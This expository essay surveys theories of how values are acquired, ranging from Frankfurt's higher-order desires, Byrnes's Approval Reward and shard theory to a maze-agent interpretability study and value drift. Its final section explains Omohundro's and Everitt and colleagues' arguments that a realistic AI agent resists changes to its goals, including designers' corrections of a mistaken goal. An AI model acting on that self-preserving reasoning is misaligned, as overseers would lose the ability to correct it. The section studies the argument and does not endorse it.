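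Internalised values can disadvantage the people who hold them, so it is puzzling that people can acquire them. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that working out from scratch which long-term habits will keep a person alive is too difficult, so a learner does better by adopting goals that earlier generations have tested. On this view, a young learner is ready for independence when one more reward from the caregiver would improve the learner's internal model too little to justify giving it.

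This explains why people internalise norms that are useful to them, but not why they internalise norms that benefit others and harm themselves. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* (2003), Herbert Gintis explained this with a model in which a single gene controls whether people can internalise norms at all. Suppose, using invented figures, that people who internalise everything their elders teach gain 5 from norms such as cleanliness and lose 2 from norms of self-sacrifice. People with the gene do better by 3 than people without it, so the gene spreads, and the norms of self-sacrifice spread with it. Someone who could internalise only the useful norms would gain the full 5, so the argument depends on people being unable to do that. Gintis adds that competition between groups would favour norms of self-sacrifice that help the group over norms that only harm the person who follows them,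 although groups can also sustain harmful norms.

Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson (2017), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norm Internalization*, modelled people who decide whether to contribute to a group effort and whether to punish those who don't. Each person weighs material gain against the value of following the norm. In the simulations, the weight on the norm readily evolved from zero. The simulated people also differed widely, from some who ignored the norm to others who followed it even at a great loss to themselves.

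Both models assume a distinction that experiments struggle to measure, between valuing a norm and following it for fear of being found out. In Gavrilets and Richerson's model, a person with a high weight on the norm by definition values following it, even when nobody can punish them. The results show that natural selection could produce such people under the models' assumptions. They don't show whether a particular person who behaves well when alone is one of them or has a low weight and expects to be found out.

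## Wanting to want something else

Someone who has internalised a norm may still want to break it, and may wish they didn't want to. In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of the will on conflicts like this. He called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have a particular desire a second-order desire, which is the simplest kind of higher-order preference.

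Frankfurt imagined two drug addicts. Both want to take the drug, also want not to, and end up taking it. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to abstain, and when he takes the drug he feels that some force other than himself made him do it. The wanton addict has the same two desires but no preference about which one he acts on.

Someone can therefore have conflicting desires without disapproving of either. When Ana can't decide between pizza and noodles, she may regret whichever she gives up. Unlike when she is on her diet, though, she doesn't wish she liked that food less.

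Frankfurt also distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting to act on it. Lecture notes from Pomona College describe his example of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug. The doctor has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, Frankfurt's term for wanting a particular desire to move one to act. Frankfurt thought that having second-order volitions is what makes someone a person. Being rational isn't enough, since a wanton, who has no second-order volitions, may still reason well about how to get the drug.

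Both addicts take the drug, so their behaviour doesn't show which is which. We would learn more by offering them a pill that removes the craving, but people can want to lose a desire for purely practical reasons. In *wanting to want*, Alicorn discusses Larry, who is gay and wishes he weren't. One commenter attributes this to Larry's fear that being gay is immoral, but adds that a man in a place with few other gay men might have the same wish because being straight would make it easier to find a partner. That man would have a higher-order preference without disapproving of being gay.

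Frankfurt's theory describes what it is to disapprove of a desire but doesn't explain where the disapproval comes from. According to the Pomona notes, it also leaves open why desires about desires should stop at the second order. For example, Ana could wish she cared less about dieting, and then feel ashamed of that wish. According to Scanlon, Frankfurt's later work put more weight on wholeheartedness, an attitude towards one's own desires that he considered desirable in itself. How a person came to endorse certain desires is a separate question from whether those desires deserve more authority.

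### How approval could divide a person

In 2025 Steven Byrnes proposed that people's disapproval of their own desires comes mostly from Approval Reward. His argument has four premises.

Byrnes starts from the claim that Ana gets rewards from other people's feelings about her. If a friend looks pleased while talking to her, the reward is positive, and if the friend looks disgusted, it is negative. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes attributes this to a circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem that responds to the pleasure or displeasure another person seems to feel. If Ana sees the person as an enemy, the reward changes sign, so that person's pleasure is unpleasant to her. Her level of arousal makes the reward larger or smaller, so a boss's reaction can affect her more than a neighbour's, even if she likes them equally. Byrnes calls the people whose feelings have the strongest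 positive effect "friends and idols".

A circuit like this would make Ana want other people to be happy, but it is less obvious why it would make her want them to like her. Byrnes's answer depends on timing. The circuit responds strongly when someone makes eye contact with her or calls her name, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. In *Social drives 1* he divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

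| | The other person is thinking about Ana | The other person is not thinking about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval Reward: she wants her friends to like and admire her | Sympathy Reward: she wants her friends to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation Reward: she wants to pick fights with her enemies | Schadenfreude Reward: she wants her enemies to suffer |

Byrnes claims that imagining those feelings is rewarding too. He explains this using a fear of spiders. Evolution could give the brain a detector for a large spider in view, but not for a spider that someone says is behind the sofa. If negative reward came only from the detector, Ana would feel better as soon as she closed her eyes. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns which thoughts tend to go with the detector's response, and that these thoughts can then trigger the response themselves. In the same way, picturing a friend's admiration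 would give Ana a weak version of the reward she gets from being admired.

Byrnes thinks this is sometimes what we call pride, and he wouldn't be surprised if some people did it 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. For example, when someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he has an urge to reread it. He now thinks he is imagining that person reading and liking each paragraph.

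The third premise is that thoughts about oneself bring to mind how one looks to others. Picturing oneself limping, as an onlooker would see it, is a thought about oneself in this sense, but feeling a pain in the knee is not. Thoughts about oneself therefore seem good or bad depending partly on what other people would admire.

Byrnes holds that people experience a desire as their own when the attractive thought behind it is about themselves. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, he describes someone who wants to get out of bed but can't leave a soft pillow. The thought of the pillow and the thought "me getting up" are both attractive, but only the second is about the person. The person therefore says "I want to get up" and experiences the pillow's comfort as a force working against them. Byrnes thinks both pulls come from the brain's reward system in much the same way. He adds that the neurons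 behind a person's deepest wish for justice are probably only a centimetre or two from the ones that respond to a hunger hormone.

If all four premises are true, the desires people endorse will mostly be ones their friends and idols would admire, and many of their other desires will feel like urges. Byrnes illustrates this with someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone outdoors. If his friends and idols praise solitary walks and find reading embarrassing, he will think he really wants to walk, and when he reads instead, he will complain that he is addicted to his book. If they instead admire well-read people and find solitary walks embarrassing, he will endorse reading, and after a walk he will say that his restlessness got the better of him.

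Suppose that one evening the book attracts him with a strength of 6 and the walk with a strength of 4 (the figures are invented). Imagined approval adds 3 to whichever activity his culture admires, but only while he is thinking about the kind of person he is. In the culture that admires walking, the walk wins by 7 to 6 when he thinks about himself, but the book wins by 6 to 4 when he just looks at it. He picks up the book and disapproves of doing so. In the culture that admires reading, the book wins both times and he feels no conflict. He would feel conflicted there on a restless evening, when the walk attracts him more.

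Byrnes expects this division to predict which desires people use willpower to resist and which they would remove with drugs or therapy if they could. His example also avoids a problem with Frankfurt's example of drug addiction, because few people have strong moral views about reading in bed. Most of us disapprove of drug addiction, and experimental philosophers have warned that this disapproval alone may lead us to see the craving as foreign to the addict's true self.

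### Self-deception, rationalisation and bargaining

Some evolutionary psychologists explain the same pattern by an evolved instinct for self-deception. The biologist Robert Trivers, for example, argued that people hide their selfish motives from themselves because this helps them deceive others. Byrnes rejects a dedicated instinct of this kind as neurologically implausible. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is also hard to explain by self-deception, because he is aware of his craving and disowns it anyway.

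Byrnes used to favour motivated reasoning, an explanation he associates with sociologists, in which people would like to have admirable desires and so find reasons to believe that they do. He now thinks that no rationalisation is necessary, because the admired desire really does seem better whenever the person thinks about themselves. The two explanations are hard to distinguish by observing behaviour, because someone who has talked himself into believing that he wants to read less might take a pill to achieve it, just like someone to whom reading less really seems better.

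The American psychiatrist George Ainslie explained inner conflict without any reference to approval. He described it as bargaining between a person's present and future selves, which is necessary because people's preferences change as a temptation gets closer. In his model, the present value of a reward is

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where k sets how steeply the person discounts delayed rewards. Suppose pizza on Friday is worth 4 to Ana when she eats it, keeping to her diet that evening is worth 10 three days later, and k is 1 per day. On Monday the pizza is worth 4/5 = 0.8 and the diet 10/8 = 1.25, so she prefers the diet. By Thursday each is worth 2. On Friday evening the pizza is worth 4 and the diet only 10/4 = 2.5, so she eats the pizza. A discount of a fixed percentage per day would not produce this reversal, because it would always reduce both values in the same proportion.

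So on Monday, Ana has a reason to wish that she wouldn't want pizza on Friday. On Friday she can still resist if she treats the evening as a precedent, believing that eating pizza now means eating it every Friday. Over nine Fridays, eating pizza every time has a present value of 5.44 and dieting every time 5.51, so she prefers to diet even at the door of the shop. Over eight Fridays she still prefers pizza, by 5.37 to 5.34. The precedent helps only while Ana trusts her future selves to follow it, so one lapse can undo her resolve. Ainslie distinguished resolve from suppression, in which a person shuts out a temptation without weighing it up. He considered suppression unstable.

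Ainslie's model explains why people make resolutions and later break them. It is less suited to the unwilling addict, who disapproves of his craving while he is giving in to it. *How is Willpower Possible* (Sripada, 2012) describes the puzzle that using willpower seems to require a person to want most of all to act on a desire and, at the same moment, to want most of all to resist it. Sripada's solution is a "divided mind". Byrnes's account suggests another, in which a person in bed can switch within seconds between thinking of the pillow and thinking of getting up, and find each thought attractive while it lasts. The person can then make getting up more likely by thinking about the train they might miss.

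Byrnes and Ainslie also disagree about what keeps someone saving for a car they will buy in three months. In Ainslie's model, the saver compares long series of choices. Byrnes thinks the saver usually gets an immediate reward, from pride in the plan or from telling friends about it. We could test the two explanations by asking people to save in secret for something their friends would find ridiculous. If Byrnes is right, they should find this much harder than saving for something their friends admire, even if they want both equally. Ainslie's discount curve has considerable support from experiments on animals and people. Byrnes's account has had no comparable test, but it explains why the same two hobbies could swap places in different cultures.

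### How well the premises hold up

The most speculative part of the account is the circuit that Byrnes thinks produces both compassion and the wish to be liked. He is confident that the brain has innate detectors for other people and learns to predict their responses, but he is much less sure of this circuit and calls his sketch of it oversimplified at best. He guesses that the neurons that mark someone as a friend or an enemy are in the hypothalamus, but nobody has identified them. The rest of the argument could hold without this circuit. Even if approval is rewarding only because babies learn to associate it with food and warmth, imagined approval could still influence what people endorse.

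People with weak social emotions offer a more direct test. Byrnes suggests that sociopaths get little Approval Reward because their physiological arousal is low. He uses this to explain the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that they often try to win pity, which wouldn't feel bad to someone who doesn't mind how they look. If he is right, sociopaths should have as many conflicting desires as anyone else but disown few of them. This would fit his suggestion that at least some of them lack a firm sense of self. But when a reader asked him how sociopaths' preferences about their own desires work, he replied that he didn't know.

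A theory based on a single circuit also has to explain why some people are very compassionate but care little about being liked, while others are the opposite. Byrnes proposes that people differ in when the circuit responds. Someone who reacts to eye contact but barely notices people in the distance will get most of her rewards while others are thinking about her, so she will mainly learn to want their admiration. He suggests that many autistic people find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, which would leave them with a weaker wish to be liked but more typical levels of compassion. This explanation is possible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any combination of the two traits would fit some pattern of attention.

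Byrnes thinks imagined approval gives people at least a slight reason to follow a norm even when they are certain that nobody will find out, at least in the short term. He compares this to feeling anxious while sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, despite knowing that it can't escape. He also holds that people unlearn desires that stop predicting reward, which suggests that the effect might fade.

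His neuroscience could explain why it might last. He proposes that some of the brain's predictors learn only while a person is attending to what is actually happening, and that imagining uses their predictions without changing them. If the predictor behind Approval Reward works this way, years of imagined praise would not teach it that no praise was coming. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated learner depended on a similar arrangement, in which its internal network stopped learning when the caregiver left.

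The evidence for a link between thoughts about oneself and an imagined observer is mostly introspective, and Byrnes accepts that the link's strength may vary between people. *The Active Self* also describes the sense of a single inner self that does the wanting as common but not universal. It quotes an anthropologist who works with Haitian Vodou practitioners, for whom instructions from spirits are an ordinary part of life. A practitioner might experience such an instruction as coming from outside and still endorse it completely. Disapproving of a motive would then be separate from feeling that it is foreign, although the person who can't leave the pillow does both.

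Some people endorse values that nobody around them admires, which is a problem for the conclusion. Byrnes discusses earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate the money. Outsiders tended to assume that the donors really wanted the money and status. He thinks the practice spread because a community now admires it, but that doesn't explain why people adopted it before such a community existed. He also argues that people who reject the norms around them usually take their norms from somewhere else, such as historical figures, film characters or an ideal of authenticity. This would probably apply to the early donors too.

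Because admirers are this easy to find, the theory could account for almost any value. To test it properly, researchers would have to record whom people admire before their values change. Byrnes says that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. If so, teenagers should change whom they look up to before they change which desires they disown. Byrnes claims only that admired desires make up a disproportionate share of the endorsed ones, so a few exceptions wouldn't refute him. The man who wants to be straight only to find a partner more easily could be one of them.

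Approval also doesn't easily explain how people came to punish those who break norms. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that punishing a liar shows that you value honesty only if people already know that those who value honesty punish liars. If nobody in a group had ever punished liars, nobody could expect approval for doing it, so approval could keep the practice going but not start it. Sympathy for victims might explain why people began to punish harmful acts, but not why they also punish harmless ones, such as by mocking each other's clothes.

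Byrnes replied with a two-step model. First, anger begins without any concern for approval. If one sister wants pizza, the other wants sushi and their parents can buy only one, each is making the other's evening worse, and they may start to treat each other as enemies. Second, people who have seen many such quarrels learn that anger at someone usually means objecting to what that person is doing. Someone who wants to impress a friend who loves baggy jeans can then do it by sneering at skinny ones. This answers the reader's objection, though Byrnes admits he hasn't worked out how a disagreement turns someone into an enemy. The model also means that Approval Reward can't explain norm enforcement by itself.

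### Conflict without disapproval

Byrnes concludes that an artificial agent without Approval Reward could have conflicting desires without the inner division people feel. Such an agent would judge its desires by their results. If it wants to cure cancer, it has a reason to keep wanting that, because the desire makes a cure more likely. It would therefore mostly want to have the desires it already had, and would not come to see one desire as its true self and another as foreign.

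Byrnes tentatively thinks that having one desire does not give an agent a reason to get rid of its others, and suggests the example of an agent with diminishing returns from each goal. Suppose it has ten hours to divide between two projects and values the result at log x + log y, where x and y are the hours it spends on each and log is the natural logarithm. Five hours on each gives 3.22, while nine hours on one and one on the other gives 2.20. As the time for either project approaches zero, the total falls without limit. The agent therefore wants to keep both projects, even though they compete for its time.

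This works because the agent judges every option, including changes to itself, by one formula that stays the same over time. An agent that discounted rewards as Ainslie described would have no such formula. On Monday it would want to remove the craving it expected to have on Friday. Designers usually avoid this by discounting rewards at a constant rate, but the example shows that an agent without Approval Reward can still want to be rid of a desire. Unlike the unwilling addict, though, this agent would not disapprove of the craving while having it, since on Friday it would prefer the pizza.

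Byrnes's conclusion may not apply to language models, which learn by imitating people. He accepts that they already behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, and takes no position on whether this will last as they become more capable. His argument mainly concerns agents that get their abilities from reinforcement learning or planning. One reader doubted that such agents would dominate, since companies have strong commercial reasons to prefer systems they can predict and steer. Byrnes expects the profits from autonomous agents to outweigh those reasons.

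Byrnes says that nobody yet knows how to program Approval Reward into a machine. He expects that if a trainer secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would come to want people to notice it following the rules, but would take no pride in following them. One reader worried that an agent rewarded for gaining people's approval would learn to fool them. Another pointed out that people don't care whether birds approve of their lunch, and that an advanced AI might be just as indifferent to human opinion.

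## Many small values or one value function

Someone who wants both to stay in bed and to get up has at least two values. The brain might organise these through a single value function that scores every option in every situation, many small influences that are each active only in certain situations, or one general aim that outranks the rest. These arrangements can produce the same behaviour on an ordinary day but lead to different choices when values conflict.

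### A baby and a pouch of juice

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. Their main example is a baby who drinks some juice. The sweetness triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens whatever it was computing just beforehand, a step called credit assignment. If the baby was reaching for a juice pouch, it will be more likely to reach for one the next time it sees one. Later the baby learns to move around to find a pouch, and then to think about where one might be.

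Pope and Turner use the term "shard" for a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which it was rewarded. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile strengthening thoughts such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. Unlike the separate learners in Dulberg's simulations, shards need not correspond one-to-one with reward sources. For example, sweetness could train one shard for juice and another for lollipops.

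When several shards are active, each makes the person more likely to choose the kind of plan that used to bring its reward. Pope and Turner call this bidding. For example, a toddler might want juice but also dislike upsetting her sister, who is holding the only pouch in sight.

| Plan | Juice | Sister's feelings | Total with the sister there | Total if she leaves the pouch behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
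| Take the pouch | 6 | −8 | −2 | 6 |
| Ask a parent for another | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

While her sister is in the room, the toddler asks for another pouch, a plan that suits both shards. When her sister leaves, the second shard becomes inactive and the toddler takes the pouch, even though she has learned nothing new.

Older people can also plan which situations to enter. In *Shard Theory*, David Udell (2022) describes someone who turns down a prestigious law school because it would feed an egotistical streak they dislike, although the salary would serve their other goals. He explains this as a negotiation in which the person's other shards prevent a change that would weaken them later, and he gives the same explanation for why most people avoid heroin. But a single value function could produce both choices if the person used it to judge what they would become. Udell's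 third case, someone who carefully avoids bars but drinks heavily once alcohol is in front of them, is better evidence that some values depend on the situation.

Pope has also suggested that values learned early are the first to guide decisions, which leaves fewer situations for later values to influence. He assumes that the brain gradually prunes circuits it doesn't use, so a value lasts longer if it keeps influencing decisions. For example, most children learn not to steal long before they hear of utilitarianism, which could justify robbing a bank if the money made enough people happier. Because they already value not stealing, they might reject utilitarianism, apply it only to questions such as which charity to support, or adopt a version that includes a rule against stealing.

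Pope thinks this explains why people's values change less as they get older, although stable social surroundings could explain that too. His idea is harder to reconcile with the vegetarians in Rozin's survey, many of whom had turned against a food they used to eat. Pope could reply that an even earlier value, such as a dislike of cruelty, already influenced the same decisions. To test his idea, researchers would have to record the order in which people acquired their values.

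### Genes, conscious plans and a rival explanation

Pope and Turner hold that genes supply crude reward circuits and that people learn most of their values from scratch. They argue that genes can't attach fear directly to the idea of death, because nothing in the genome specifies where in the brain that idea will form. Critics cite evidence from behaviour genetics. A 2015 analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits found an average heritability of 0.49, meaning genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation between people. For political values the figure is about 0.4.

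Turner replied that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, although evolution is unlikely to have built it in directly. Genes could affect how well a brain region learns or how it is wired at the start. They could also make company more rewarding to one child than to another, so the two learn different values from similar experiences. These replies answer the basic objection because heritability measures differences between people, not how they acquired their values.

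The twin studies also found that growing up in the same family typically had little effect on how similar people were, which is harder for shard theory to explain. If values come from a history of rewards, children praised and scolded by the same parents should resemble each other more than their genes alone would make them. Shard theorists would have to argue that siblings are rewarded very differently, or that most of the rewards that matter come from outside the home.

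Another objection is that people learn in many ways besides reward. Someone reaching for juice in an office fridge may stop when they remember that it belongs to a colleague, and people adopt many long-term plans because others describe or demonstrate them. Shard theory can explain the first case, since a shard for getting on with colleagues could make the person stop. The theory also allows the brain to learn by predicting what it will perceive. But Udell concedes that people get better with age at learning from their mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new reward or punishment. The innate reward circuits are too simple to recognise such mistakes, and he has no good explanation of what does.

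A third complaint is that a single value function that takes context into account predicts the same behaviour. A function that scores taking the pouch at −2 when the sister is present and at 6 when she is absent would produce every choice in the table above. To find out whether an agent has many values or one flexible function, researchers would need to look inside it or test it in situations unlike those in which it learned.

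### Cheese or the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of a small agent, a neural network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right, so heading for that corner brought reward about as reliably as heading for the cheese. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and went to the corner.

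The agent's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the two required different turns, always guessing the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. Nearby cheese behind a wall therefore attracted the agent more than its walking distance would suggest, as one would expect if seeing cheese nearby triggered the agent's pursuit of it.

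Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels, each a grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. Replacing those channels' values with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else changed the agent's preferred move at the junction in 40% of cases, compared with only 11% when the values came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising a single number in one channel often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze, although it was harder to steer to places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also represent its position.

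One reward had thus trained an agent to pursue either of two things depending on the situation, as shard theory predicts. But the 11 channels represent where the cheese is, not how much the agent values it, and a single value function would also need the cheese's location. The researchers also made the agent largely ignore the cheese in one maze by subtracting the activity that the cheese normally adds, but hiding the cheese might have had the same effect. An edit that made the agent value the cheese less would be better evidence for separate values, provided the network still registered where the cheese was and valued the corner as before.

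A later master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, summarised in *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, found a different arrangement in an agent with more targets. This agent had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The same channels responded to all four targets, at different levels, instead of each target having its own channels. Their activity over time was very similar whichever target was present (average correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 in two layers). With 4.8 added to every value in one layer, an agent that normally took the blue key first went for the green one 94% of the time.

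Shards therefore can't always be separate pieces of a network, although they might still be separate patterns of activity in shared pieces. The thesis tested one game and a small network, and many of its edits pushed the network far outside its normal range. The keys were also steps in one task, so they didn't conflict as the cheese and the corner did. However, in mazes without locks, where keys were useless, the agent still took the blue key first 93% of the time. This resembles a means becoming an end, but it could equally be a habit, because the keys had always been useful when they appeared in training.

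### One value above the rest

*The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) proposes a hierarchy of values with three levels. Basic values, at the bottom, are innate rewards and punishments such as food, pain and other people's esteem. Contextual values, in the middle, predict basic ones in particular situations. An ultimate value, at the top, is one that a person pursues in every situation, such as "do not lie" or "conquer new territory".

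Rigoli imagines Alexander the Great choosing between conquest, philosophy and luxury. The table shows Rigoli's figures for the chance of reward in each place. The averages assume that Alexander expects to spend half his time in the palace and a quarter in each of the other places, and that all three aims attract him equally at first.

| Place | Conquest | Philosophy | Luxury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlefield | 0.9 (charge) | 0.2 (flee) | 0.2 (flee) |
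| Palace | 0.4 (rally the nobles) | 0.4 (talk to philosophers) | 0.6 (drink) |
| Public square | 0.9 (parade) | 0.5 (talk to philosophers) | 0.3 (court women) |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.425 |

Conquest has the highest average reward, so Alexander adopts it. He then pursues it even in the palace, where luxury would reward him more. Rigoli thinks the brain accepts such losses because a general rule saves it from working out what is best in each new situation. Although Alexander's brain selected conquest for the rewards it brings, he now pursues it for its own sake.

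Strong cues can override an ultimate value. In one version of the model, Alexander sees things typical of a palace 90% of the time when he is in one and 20% of the time elsewhere. Seeing them raises his estimate of the probability that he is in a palace from 50% to 82%. The expected chance of reward is now 0.54 for luxury and 0.49 for conquest, so he drinks. If he had expected to spend only a third of his time in palaces, the chance would still have been higher for conquest, at 0.55 compared with 0.49 for luxury. Rigoli applies the same idea to an alcoholic whose ultimate value is family life, and to moral dilemmas in which people become more willing to kill one person as the number they could save rises.

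In this model, a person can also pursue an aim energetically while getting little reward from it. Rigoli's example is a believer who thinks the purpose of life is to suffer for their sins. They pursue this with vigour because every alternative seems much worse, perhaps leading to hell, but their mood is low because suffering is unpleasant. The model is less suited to Frankfurt's unwilling addict. When a cue wins, the model selects a different value, so nothing in it represents the addict's disapproval while he takes the drug. To represent that disapproval, the model would have to let the brain keep its usual ranking active alongside the one the cue produced.

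### Words and categories

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, proposed in 2023 that human values are mainly verbal concepts that have gained value. On this view, a child learns the word "honesty" largely from how other people talk, and the concept becomes attractive through its links with approval and other rewards. It can then guide the child in any situation that the word seems to fit. This would explain how a value reaches situations in which nobody rewarded it, which Rigoli attributed to an unknown process of abstraction in the example of respecting tradition. It also suggests that people settle many conflicts by changing how they describe the situation. Someone torn between honesty and kindness may feel better about a lie after calling it tact. But the account can't explain the incentives acquired by rats or the maze agent, because they have no words.

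In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that values also exist in how a person divides up their options. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters to separate meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself, "should I have meat or dairy?"

The question Masha asks first can change what she eats, even if her religion no longer affects how much she likes any dish. Suppose she would enjoy a spicy lamb dish at 9, a mild lamb dish at 1, a spicy cheese curry at 6 and mild cheese pasta at 5, and that she first picks the category with the higher average. If she first asks "meat or dairy?", she picks dairy, which averages 5.5 to meat's 5, and then has the curry. If she first asks "spicy or mild?", she picks spicy, which averages 7.5 to mild's 3, and then has the lamb.

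Someone who locates values only in rewards could reply that Masha's categories merely reflect what she used to value. Aronowitz agrees that this would be true of some machines, whose categories follow from their rewards. An engineer building one robot to trim a hedge maze and another to walk through it would first decide what to reward, then choose a representation for each robot by weighing the quality of the plans it leads to against the computation it requires. The trimmer needs to know the height of the hedges, while the walker needs only a floor plan.

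People's categories depend less closely on their current rewards. Updating categories with every change of values would take a lot of effort, and some categories come from language. In a 2018 study that Aronowitz describes, Gerwien and von Stutterheim asked people to press a key whenever a new event began in a video. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which matches how the two languages use verbs of motion. Aronowitz concludes that categories are part of valuing because they shape choices in ways that a person's current rewards can't explain.

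The evidence supports the claim that categories have their own sources, but the example of dividing a walk at each turn doesn't involve a moral value. Aronowitz found no study of whether abandoned values survive in people's categories. Masha's question might also be just a habit. If she dropped it as soon as a friend pointed out that it had made her miss out on the lamb, there would be little reason to say that she still valued keeping meat and dairy apart.

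### A lie in an unfamiliar place

The accounts differ most clearly on what happens when a person faces an old temptation in new surroundings. Suppose Ana learned to be honest at home and at school. She is now filling in an expenses form at a new job, where nothing reminds her of home or school, and she could claim too much without being caught.

| Account | What should affect Ana's honesty |
|---|---|
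| Shard theory | It should be weaker here, and reminders of home or school should strengthen it |
| Rigoli's hierarchy | If honesty is her ultimate value, it should hold here without reminders, and only strong temptations should weaken it |
| Millidge's verbal concepts | It should depend on whether she thinks of the extra claim as lying or as rounding up |
| Aronowitz's categories | It should depend on whether she sorts claims into true and false or only into those above and below the spending limit |

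The simplest test is therefore to remove familiar cues and see whether the value weakens. The last two accounts would be harder to separate, since a new description often brings new categories with it. Experimenters could change how the form groups the possible claims while keeping its wording the same, and then do the reverse.

Shard theorists could explain honesty in the new office by saying that Ana's shard had become general enough to respond to the idea of a lie. To avoid fitting the explanation to the result, they would have to state in advance which situations had trained the shard and how far it should generalise. Nobody can list every occasion on which a person's honesty was rewarded, but researchers can do this for an artificial agent. In the maze study, the agent's pursuit of cheese depended on how close the cheese looked, as shard theory would predict, but the agent could not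 have represented a general principle or put one into words.

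## Value drift: what drives it and what holds it back

Value drift is change over time in what an agent pursues for its own sake, measured against a stated starting point. An agent's behaviour can change without it. Ana might pad her expenses form at the new job and become scrupulous again as soon as something reminds her of home, and her values might have stayed the same throughout. To detect drift, we would have to compare the agent with its earlier self while keeping its beliefs, bodily state and situation the same. If it still ranks the outcomes differently, its values have drifted.

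New information can look like value drift. In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) give the example of someone who copies a prestigious person's haircut. That person has a new end if they have come to like the haircut itself, but not if they copy it because they expect it to make people like them.

A goal that was wrong from the start is also different from value drift. When the maze agent went to the corner instead of the cheese, it was pursuing a goal it had already learned in training, so its values had not drifted.

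Hunger and bad moods change what people want for an hour or a day, but the change reverses by itself, so it isn't drift. A lasting change in how much something matters to a person, like Ana's growing concern for her friends' approval, is drift if the starting point includes how much each thing mattered.

### Why a planner would protect its goals

There is a well-known argument that a capable agent will not let its goals drift. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), presented it as a prediction about almost every sufficiently powerful AI system. It has four premises:

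1. The agent chooses actions by predicting how well the results will serve its goals.
2. It can foresee that its goals might change.
3. It expects its future self to act on whatever goals it has by then.
4. It judges that future by the goals it has now.

If all four are true, the agent will usually expect a change of goals to turn out badly and will try to prevent it. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, and so works against everything it used to want. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists being made to want to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. If it plays ten games of chess a day and would give half its time to checkers, it compares ten games with five. It gives no weight to the pleasure it would take in checkers, because it doesn't want to play checkers yet.

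Omohundro argues that AI systems will become more consistent even if they don't start out that way, because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, always heading for a city they prefer to the one they're in. Bales states the general version in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. Unless an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility (the average worth of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), someone can offer it a series of trades in which it is certain to lose something it values.

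This supports the first premise better than the fourth. An agent that wants only chess on Monday and only checkers on Tuesday can be consistent on each day. A trader who knew about the switch could sell the agent a chess set on Monday and buy it back cheaply on Tuesday, but that puts pressure on the agent only if such traders exist.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proved which planners the argument applies to. In its example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives every situation the top score of 1. Suppose, using invented figures, that honest play scores an average of 0.6 per move, an agent with no interest in winning would score 0.1, and each move counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The total over all future moves is then ten times the score per move.

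| Agent | How it scores its future moves | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will play as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing that it will stop trying to win | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might change its goal by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues proved the stronger result that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself even when it breaks ties at random.

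The realistic agent protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one. If its designers made a mistake in the original goal, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they built it to learn its goal gradually, it may modify itself to stop learning.

The theorem also covers only changes that the agent chooses knowing their effects. Everitt and colleagues say that ordinary learning methods such as Sarsa and Q-learning do not count as self-modification in their framework. The theorem therefore leaves out most of the ways animals and people acquire new ends. A rat doesn't decide whether a light that comes before food will gain value. A person could avoid the light to prevent this, as some people avoid heroin, but only if they foresaw the change.

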